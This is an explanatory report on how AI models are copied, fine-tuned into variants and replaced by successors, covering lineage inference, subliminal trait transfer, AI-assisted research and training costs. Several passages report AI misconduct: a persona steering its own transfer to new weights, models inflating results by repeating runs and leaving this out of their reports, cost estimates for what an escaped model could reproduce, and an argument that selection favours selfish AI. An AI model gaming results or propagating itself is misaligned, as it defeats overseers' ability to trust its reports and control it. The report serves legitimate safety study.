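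Laufer and colleagues call the metadata the models' DNA, but the comparison is loose. A license is a legal label, and replacing it doesn't change the weights. Software also fills in some documentation automatically, so sibling models may look alike because their makers used the same tools. The study provides good evidence that developers' choices shift in consistent directions, but little evidence about how models' behavior changes from one generation to the next.

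### Working out who descends from whom

The parent labels on Hugging Face are voluntary, and nobody checks them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to infer family trees without these labels or access to the weights, using the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of that increase. A child's probabilities should therefore differ from its parent's only on the task used for its own fine-tuning, but from its grandparent's on two tasks.

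The researchers tested this on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. With the original training examples, their main method found the right parent 74 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for a simpler method based on the similarity of outputs. With other examples of the same kind, the figures were 56 and 51 percent. Random guessing would be right about one time in six in the smaller trees. The main method's advantage is therefore small when the training data are secret. The test conditions were also favorable, with a known common ancestor, a full list of tasks and no missing models or merges.

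Access to the weights makes the problem much easier. In the same trees, measuring the distances between sets of weights revealed every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights to test whether one model descends from another, as claimed. The test checks whether the knowledge the child kept from the parent, plus the knowledge that the difference in their weights suggests it lost, adds up to the parent's knowledge. It is meant to expose stolen models and false claims that one model is another's parent. In the paper's theory, every true descendant should match, so a mismatch counts against descent, but a match alone doesn't prove it.

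### Variants that AI systems helped to make

Current models can do some of the work of making variants. Researchers studied whether a persona, a character that a model adopts, could direct its own transfer to other weights. They took a Reddit prompt that tells the model it is an "awakened" AI, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 224 conversations to create a version that readily adopted this persona.

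With the prompt in place, that version and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the discussion into a list of topics, behaviors and phrases, then played the user in 50 new conversations with the persona. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-4o on these conversations alone. The resulting variant inherited the persona through text, as in distillation, not through the first version's altered weights.

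To test the transfer, the researchers had each model rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, without the persona's prompt. Each model's score was its rating for the persona minus the average of its other six ratings. The original GPT-4o scored −1.08, the version the researchers trained scored +0.88, and the one trained on the persona's own plan scored +1.38. The same 50 conversations had much less effect on Meta's Llama 3.3, whose score rose from +0.25 to +0.42.

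A second test gave weak evidence that fine-tuning transferred the persona. The first version had to pick out its own answer from a pair. When the other answer came from the new variant with the persona's prompt, the first version was right in 29 of 50 cases, which is not clearly better than chance. But it was right in 49 of 50 cases when the variant ran without the prompt, and it mistook answers from an unmodified GPT-4o with the prompt for its own 39 times. The prompt alone was therefore enough to cause these mistakes. The rating test is better evidence of a change in the weights, although it used only four trials per model and measured a stated preference. The persona decided what to pass on but did not carry out the transfer alone, since the researchers designed the procedure and provided access to the fine-tuning service.

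The AI Village, a project in which agents from different companies work together online, gave its agents more of the practical work. The organizers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a leader for the group, using adapters on open models. The agents chose Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Their first dataset had 35 rows, 10 of them scenarios that Opus 4.7 had invented and 25 of them extracts from the group's history. No later dataset had more than 89 rows, but even simple changes in behavior usually take hundreds or thousands of examples.

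On the tenth attempt, the agents got a fine-tuned Qwen model running in the Village. It sent a chat message but could not use any of its other tools. On the third day, the organizers told the agents to use the most capable model available. The agents then fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on 22 rows of training data that they had produced by prompting Kimi to act as a leader. The new leader was somewhat confused about its own identity at first, but it went on to direct the others for 20 hours over five days as they built a working dashboard of Village activity.

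The agents handled most steps of making a variant, from writing the data to running the training, but it is unclear how much the training achieved. The exercise was a single run, and the agents did not compare the trained Kimi with an ordinary Kimi given the 22 rows as a prompt. The small Qwen model probably failed because it was too weak, and Kimi could use the Village's tools before the agents trained it.

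## How is a successor trained, and what does it inherit?

Developers first run experiments to choose a design and a training method, then pre-train the successor, and then post-train it. The successor inherits none of an earlier model's weights, but that model can influence every stage.

### From experiments to a finished model

Experiments come first because a full training run is too expensive to repeat many times. Researchers try out changes to the network, the data or the training procedure on a small scale and keep those that produce a better model for the same computing power. Anthropic has sometimes called these improvements compute multipliers, writes Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The name comes from a simple relation:

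effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

If new methods make training three times as efficient, developers can get the same capabilities from a third of the computing power, or better capabilities from the same amount. Developers can reuse this gain, called a compute multiplier, when they train later models with new weights, if the methods still work at the larger size.

Pre-training often has several stages. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the smallest model in the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 family, has 0.6 billion weights. According to Hintze, its developers trained it first on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on text with a lot of reasoning, and finally on long documents. The total was about 36 trillion tokens.

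Developers can use existing models in post-training. Alibaba made the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B partly by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. An existing model can also run this stage. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, given only a loosely specified prompt.

### What an older model can pass on

A successor most dependably inherits the training recipe, which includes the network's design, the choice of data and the training code. Hintze's experiments use a short program as a "genome" that specifies how the child should learn its weights, rather than the weights themselves. A company's training code has much the same role. If an older model wrote part of that code, its mistakes can persist. A faulty data filter, for example, would affect every model that developers trained with it until someone noticed.

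An older model can also write some of the successor's training data, and this part is called synthetic data. Developers can filter it. For example, they can ask the older model for many solutions to a programming problem, run them all and keep only the ones that work. The successor then learns from solutions that are better than the older model's average output, so it can surpass the older model on such tasks.

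Distillation can convey more, especially if the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and gives Canberra a probability of 90 percent and Sydney 6 percent. A student that trains only on the teacher's text will usually see "Canberra" and nothing else. A student that trains on the probabilities also learns how sure the teacher was and which mistake it was most likely to make. The usual measure of the remaining difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

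*D* = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v*, *Q*(*v*) is the probability the student gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *D* is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical. People outside the company that owns the teacher often have only the text it generates, with or without permission to train on it.

Grading passes less information to a successor. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and software can check a calculation or a program but not the quality of an essay. For tasks like essay writing, developers can have an existing model do the scoring. The successor receives no text from the grader, but it learns to produce what the grader scores highly. If the grader scores confident answers too highly, the successor will tend to become more confident. Thinking Machines estimates that a single score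 conveys only about one bit, so grading can pass on a preference much more easily than a body of facts.

The last channel needs no decision by the developer. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on publicly available information from the internet, where people post a lot of text that earlier models wrote. Anyone can try to use this channel deliberately. For example, Hintze's paper ends with a request that any AI model that reads it or is trained on it not make itself evolve.

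### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Removing every mention of an older model's quirks from synthetic data doesn't always keep them out of its successor, as Cloud and colleagues found in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's output. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes named the cat as its favorite animal and made cat puns.

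Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B later that year. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it occurs most consistently when the student and the teacher derive from the same model. A plausible explanation is that the prompt about cats slightly shifts many of the teacher's probabilities, including those for numbers. When a student with the same underlying weights learns to reproduce the shifts in the numbers, it also picks up some of the liking for cats. There is no reason to expect the two to be linked in an unrelated network.

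This kind of inheritance may not require a shared base model. If it did, variants would be exposed, but a successor, which starts from random weights, would be exposed only in post-training, and only if its teacher was another model made from the same new base. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work from 2026 by Draganov and colleagues in which traits also passed between different models when the teacher answered questions on a broad range of subjects. The synthetic data in a real training run are probably closer to those answers than to lists of numbers. They also give a trait more chances to show up faintly in the text itself, where any student could learn it.

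In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's, and the traits formed clear clusters within which this transfer occurred. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss some of what the student picked up. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) score existing data by how well they agree with a prompted teacher and train the student on the selection, so the teacher doesn't need to write anything. An older model might therefore influence a successor's character just by helping to choose its training data.

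It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to training with adapters. If that is right, a developer who trains all of a model's weights has less to worry about. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is hard to check on the GPT models. So far, there is good evidence that hidden traits can pass between closely related models during fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that they can pass to a successor during pre-training.

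### A model that teaches its child

Hintze ran the most direct test so far of how much a successor can learn from its predecessor alone, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the parent to train a child with the same design but random starting weights. The child had to learn from samples of the parent's writing because the parent's training data were unavailable and, at 36 trillion tokens, would have been too large to fit in a genome anyway.

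The genome in this experiment is the text of a program. Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write such a program, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to produce the genome when prompted with "Let there be life!", while keeping its other probabilities close to the original. Reproduction then took place in these steps:

1. The parent writes out the genome, and a computer runs it.
2. The program collects a body of text from the parent. Each sample starts from an empty document and has up to 1,024 tokens. The program draws every token according to the parent's probabilities, without favoring the likelier ones, and discards samples that only repeat a single token.
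3. The program builds a network with random weights and trains it on this text to match the parent's probabilities for every token.
4. At regular intervals during training, the child also practices writing out the genome.

Hintze took children from different points in one long training run, after between 25 million and 2 billion tokens. Each child then received a further 20 percent of training while the step size fell to zero, which gives about the same result as a separate run of that length. The largest child took about two days to train on an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, or three on a consumer graphics card.

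Children trained on about 1 billion tokens or more wrote mostly working genomes, many of them exact copies. A genome written by the child trained on 800 million tokens was used to train a grandchild.

They learned much less of what the parent knew. Hintze tested this with 100 facts, 20 programming tasks and seven benchmarks. For the benchmarks, the measure was recovery, the share of the parent's advantage over guessing that the child attained:

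recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

For example, if guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 55 percent, a child that scores 35 percent has a recovery of one third, because it gains 10 of the parent's 30 points over guessing. The child trained on 2 billion tokens had an average recovery of about one third.

Longer training would help, but it is unclear how much. The curve that best fits the results levels off at a recovery of 0.41 ± 0.09, but a straight line, which never levels off, fits just as well. Hintze also estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 0.41 unless it refers to a different measure of knowledge. The divergence between the child's and parent's probabilities is clearer evidence of a limit, since it was approaching a value above zero.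 Even when the results are extrapolated to 100 billion tokens, the child remains worse than its parent at predicting text from Wikipedia.

### Why rare knowledge disappears

The child's losses followed a pattern. It agreed with its parent most on text that resembled the parent's own samples and less on text further away from them, and it kept more of the facts that the parent was surest of. Sampling explains much of this. If a piece of knowledge turns up in a fraction *p* of the parent's samples, the probability that it is missing from all of *n* samples is

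(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

Two billion tokens make up about 2 million full-length samples. A fact that the parent mentions once in 100,000 samples should appear about 20 times, so the child has some chance to learn it. A fact that the parent mentions once in 10 million samples has an 82 percent chance of never appearing. The parent may still know that fact and answer correctly when someone asks about it, but the sampling didn't include such a question.

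Training on the parent's probabilities reduces the problem slightly, because the child also learns which other words the parent might have written. But it learns this only at the points that the sampled texts reach. If no sample mentions a minor river in Peru, the child is never trained on the parent's probabilities for where that river ends.

These losses should accumulate over generations. A child that never learned a fact will rarely write it by accident, so the grandchild is even less likely to encounter it. Hintze measured only the first generation but expects each later one to lose more. He cites earlier studies in which models trained on other models' output over several generations lost the rare cases first and eventually collapsed. One of these studies found that adding real data in each generation prevents this.

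Developers do roughly this when they train a successor. They reuse the books, code and websites from which the previous model learned, which still contain the rare facts, and usually add newer material. Most of what a successor has in common with its predecessor therefore comes from shared data and a shared training recipe. Because developers still have the original data, Hintze's setup is a poor guide to how companies replace their models, but a much better one to what an escaped model or an amateur could do without that data.

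### How much of the work does AI do?

In Hintze's project, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original genomes and the rest of the code and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results. AI companies now use their models in similar ways to build the next ones, and some have begun to publish figures on this.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

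Any such percentage depends on how one divides research into tasks and weights them. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It presents the list as a first attempt that may have missed some tasks. Anthropic's figure has a further weakness, because the company used its own models to rate work its models had done. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company, which should help. The rise since February is probably more informative than the exact level, as long as the method stayed the same.

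OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

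METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much faster its models are improving, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

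Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Given the data on unreleased models, one can no longer argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would still allow that argument.

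Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. The argument has three steps:

- Progress comes from both training compute and compute multipliers. If each contributed half of the earlier growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, growth in the multipliers has to triple to double the total. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
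- Finding compute multipliers takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling it with the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much labor.
- Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

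Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the estimate. However, Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the staff's figure is uncertain too because people sometimes misjudge how much a tool helps them.

A tenfold speedup is compatible with Claude leading only about a quarter of the work, because Claude can also help with work that people lead, for example by writing code for an experiment that a researcher designed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the other 74 percent, researchers would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Cotra is roughly right, most of the speedup comes from Claude's help with work that people lead, and the share of work that AI leads greatly understates its effect.

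### An attempt to match a human discovery

In a more demanding test, Epoch AI asked whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide what to try next.

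Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that fell outside the rules. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which meant a useless method could score well by luck. Their reasoning shows they recognized this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way a person had to check everything.

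These results are consistent with Anthropic's 26 percent because the two measure different things. Anthropic counts work that Claude led within a larger effort, where people can choose the problem, notice a bad result and change course. Epoch AI gave its models an entire project without that help. Inventing a method that beats the best existing one is also a small part of what an AI company's researchers do. Claude could lead a quarter of the work by debugging, preparing data and running routine experiments, without inventing any such method.

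Both sides of the comparison also have limits. Owen and Bye tested only one discovery, and models may do better on others. Anthropic also has unreleased models that are stronger than Fable 5. But Anthropic's 26 percent figure relies on ratings by its own models, and the misleading reports in Epoch AI's test are a reason to be cautious about AI assessments of AI work.

A lack of original ideas doesn't fully explain the poor results, because the models also struggled to turn a known idea into a working training method without human help. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in their training data, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original,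 and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the full text of the paper.

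## How far apart are the costs of a copy, a variant and a successor?

Training a successor takes millions of times as much computation as running one copy of a model of the same size for a day. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is old by now, but it is a useful example because the Chinese company DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate the differences. Most leading developers don't publish such figures. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

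### Training the model

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. Training adds a second pass, backward through the network. This pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first, because at every layer the software calculates one set of gradients for the weights and another for the signals from the layer before. The total is about 6 FLOP per active weight per token:

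6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Two independent estimates fall on either side of this result. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. The rule of thumb gives only 222 billion per token because it leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An error of 12 percent either way doesn't affect the comparison, because its ratios run into the millions.

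DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so 2.79 million chip-hours equal 57 days. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 273 billion tokens per day on this cluster. At that speed, pre-training takes 54 days, and the later stages take the other three.

### Fine-tuning it

Full fine-tuning also takes 6 FLOP per active weight per token. On 10 million tokens, a fairly large dataset for teaching a style or a skill, it takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training takes about 1.5 million times as much compute because it uses about 1.5 million times as many tokens and the same number of active weights.

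At V3's training speed, one chip processes 5.5 million tokens an hour, so the whole job needs less than two chip-hours. A real job would take longer, since the software has to load the weights and small jobs use the chips less efficiently. The main obstacle is memory. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as many chips as running a model, so someone who can run V3 on eight chips would need around 80 to fine-tune it fully, even for a few minutes, but far fewer to train an adapter.

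### Running it

A stream that produces 100 tokens per second writes 8.64 million tokens in a day. At 2 FLOP for each of V3's 37 billion active weights, this takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, around 5 million times less than training. The number of weights cancels out here too:

training ÷ one stream-day = 3 × training tokens ÷ 8.64 million

The gap therefore grows with the length of the training run, not the size of the model. Qwen3-0.6B has about a thousandth as many weights as V3, but the ratio is 12.5 million because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

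Copying the file costs even less. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts V3's weights at about 1,250 gigabytes when each weight takes two bytes, and using one byte per weight halves that. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the smaller file in about nine minutes.

To run the copy, an operator needs enough memory for all 671 billion weights, although only 37 billion are active at a time. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) describes tests of V3 on one machine with eight H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 also runs at almost 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a consumer graphics card. That is slow, but it adds up to about 1.7 million tokens per day.

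### What each costs in money

DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for an H800, which puts the training run at $5.6 million. Long contracts are cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 in which an H100 cost $1.30 per hour. The table uses both prices.

The cost of the stream is based on DeepSeek's own figures for 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, a V3 variant of the same size, as relayed in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The service produced 168 billion output tokens for $87,072, or $0.52 per million, including the cost of processing users' input.

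| | FLOP | Compared with training | Hardware | Cost at $1.30 to $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | – | 2,048 H800s for 57 days | $3.6–5.6 million |
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 million times less | Around 80 chips for a few minutes | $2–4, without setup |
| One stream for a day at 100 tokens per second | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 million times less | A share of a server with at least eight H200s | $3–4.50 |

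The price of the stream is the least certain, because DeepSeek's streams ran at only 20 to 22 tokens per second and faster ones cost more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens on H100s, input and output combined, at $1.19 at 40 tokens per second per user and $4.20 at 70. On the newer GB300s, the costs at the same speeds are $0.08 and $0.18.

New hardware has thus made fast copies about 15 to 23 times cheaper to run, but it has lowered the price of raw arithmetic much less. In the survey that Epoch AI cites, a GB200 cost $3.30 per hour. It can do about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so an H100-hour's worth of arithmetic costs about $1.30 on either chip. Training may gain from other improvements in the new chips, but the cost gap between a copy and a successor has probably widened.

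These ratios apply to a successor about as large as the model it replaces. Small successors can be very cheap. Hintze's child model took about two days on an H200, which comes to less than $80 at the survey's price of $1.60 per hour. Hintze considers the same method technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present. Each of DeepSeek's eight-chip servers, for example, produced 14,800 output tokens per second. At that speed, V3 would need about 2.2 million chip-hours to write 14.8 trillion training tokens for a child, almost as many as V3's own training took.

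### How many copies the training hardware can run

Training a model takes 6 FLOP per active weight for each token, and running it takes 2. The computing power used to train a model on *D* tokens can therefore generate about 3*D* tokens with the finished model. For V3 that is 44 trillion tokens, or about 9 million per second over the 57 days of the training run. That rate is enough for about 90,000 simultaneous streams at 100 tokens per second.

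This number is too high for a real service because inference makes poorer use of the chips. Even with large batches, they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory. They also have to process input, which produces no output tokens. DeepSeek's figures for one day make it possible to estimate both effects:

- At $2 per chip-hour, the daily cost of $87,072 corresponds to an average of 1,814 chips.
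- Users sent 608 billion input tokens. The service had stored results for 342 billion of them, so the chips had to process the other 266 billion as well as generate 168 billion output tokens.
- At 2 FLOP per active weight per token, each chip did about 63 percent as much arithmetic per second as during training.
- Only 39 percent of the tokens that the chips processed were output.

Multiplying 90,000 by 0.63 and 0.39 gives about 22,000 streams, a quarter of the theoretical number. However, these 22,000 streams would have to share the output of many slower ones. At the 20 to 22 tokens per second that DeepSeek's users got, the same 2,048 chips could serve more than 100,000 streams.

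Better software raises these numbers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-H100 server, about 50 percent more than DeepSeek got from its H800s. The test used a fixed input length of 2,000 tokens, which is easier to serve efficiently than the mixed requests of real users.

A developer that finishes a training run therefore already has the hardware for tens of thousands of copies of the new model. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, since a model with ten times as many active weights needs ten times as much computing power both to train and to run. The training method does matter, because extra training that involves a lot of inference, as reinforcement learning does, takes up chips without adding proportionately to *D*.

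### From V3 to R1

A few minutes of fine-tuning is close to the cheapest way to make a useful variant. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a variant of V3 that cost far more to make and improved far more on the original. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made it. The company first made another variant, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of V3. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and science, and software checked its final answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 with a longer sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

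The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the costs at $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This is about a nineteenth of the cost of training V3, compared with roughly a millionth for the small fine-tuning job. The totals don't include DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

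Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset for R1 had about 805,000 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek trained on it for two or three passes, which would take between 1,600 and 2,300 chip-hours at V3's pre-training speed, worth less than $5,000. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, and the model made 512 attempts in each, for a total of 5.3 million. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. Running copies have to generate these attempts before the model can be trained on them, so much of the cost of this kind of variant is the cost of inference.

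The same pattern appears in much smaller models. *R2-Write* (2026), on training models to revise their own writing, reports 40 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for supervised fine-tuning and 580 for reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several small reasoning models. DeepScaleR took 3,800 A100-hours and about $4,500, while another model took 96 hours on a cheaper chip. Many individuals could afford to train such variants, though most of them couldn't afford to train R1.

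Training a variant can take more computing power than training its parent. Only about 4 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3 went to the stages after pre-training. For Composer 2.5, a variant of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor's own training took 85 percent of the computing power. If that total includes the original training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing power as Moonshot had. Variants typically need less than their parents, but this may become less common as post-training grows.

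### Successors in 2026

V3 was unusually cheap, and leading developers rarely disclose what their largest training runs cost. A plausible run in 2026 might use 100,000 H100s for 90 days, which is within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for pre-training. That is 216 million chip-hours, 77 times as many as for V3. At V3's efficiency, the run would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $280 million to $430 million.

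Spending totals suggest a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If half of that goes to research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, as in 2024, the final runs of all the models OpenAI releases would cost $2.5 billion. OpenAI releases several models a year, so that total would be an upper limit for any one of them. The estimate is rough because both shares may have changed.

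A new generation doesn't always take more compute to train than the last. OpenAI has historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-number version of GPT as for the one before, but Epoch AI considers GPT-5 an exception and estimates that it took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the growth to resume with GPT-6, because OpenAI's computing capacity had grown faster than its training runs.

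The final run is also only part of what a successor costs. For this reason, *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, warns against treating the $5 million for V3's final run as the price of a leading model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If DeepSeek had divided its spending the same way, V3 would have cost more than $50 million to develop.

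Not every developer has to repeat the experiments, however. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked at a leading company could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The cost of a successor therefore depends on how much of the training recipe its developer already has. For the company's own next model, or for an outsider with a leaked recipe, the cost of the final training run alone may be the better estimate.

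### Competition for the same chips

Developers can use the same chips for all three forms, so more of one usually means less of another. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split that year's computing power roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and inference for users. In 2024, a larger share went to research. Anthropic used most of its 2025 computing power for research and training, according to Epoch AI.

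DeepSeek's service gives a rough idea of how many running copies a developer gives up to train a successor. It produced about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, counting the chips that processed input. A developer that moves 100,000 such chips from inference to training therefore gives up about a million streams of a V3-sized model, each at 100 tokens per second, for as long as the training lasts. Customers pay for those streams, so the successor's cost to the developer includes the lost revenue.

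Much of the research half also goes into running models, for example to write synthetic data, attempt problems during reinforcement learning or work as research agents. The split between research and inference therefore doesn't match the split between successors and copies. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs accounted for only about 7 percent of spending on computing power. At any given time, then, most of a company's research chips are not training its next released model, and many may be running copies of the current one.

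Developers also don't control all the hardware that runs their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this could use up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may not be able to reassign those chips to training, even if it would rather have a successor sooner than more copies of its current model.

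## Which of the three forms could carry evolution by natural selection?

Fine-tuned variants meet the conditions for natural selection better than running copies or successors do. A variant inherits most of what its parent can do, differs from it in some way, and can have variants of its own. Running copies have identical weights, and successors are few and have characters that developers largely plan. Researchers debating AI evolution mostly accept that some kind of selection is at work, but they disagree about who or what does the selecting and whether that makes AI dangerous.

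### The argument that selection favors selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from the premises that competition between companies and between countries may weaken safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people.

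This argument requires only that later systems resemble the earlier ones that did well, not that they reproduce them exactly. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and companies with less successful designs copy the more successful ones. The looser rule spreads even though nobody set out to make AI less lawful. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because altruistic AIs lose ground to less altruistic ones made elsewhere.

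Hendrycks doesn't claim to know how future AI will work, and he notes that people predicted eclipses long before they fully understood gravity. The argument's main strength is its generality, since it covers any technology that competing organizations copy and modify. But competition has also shaped dogs and aircraft without making them act against the people who bred or built them, so the claim that selection will make AI selfish needs more support than the claim that selection will occur.

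### Domestication

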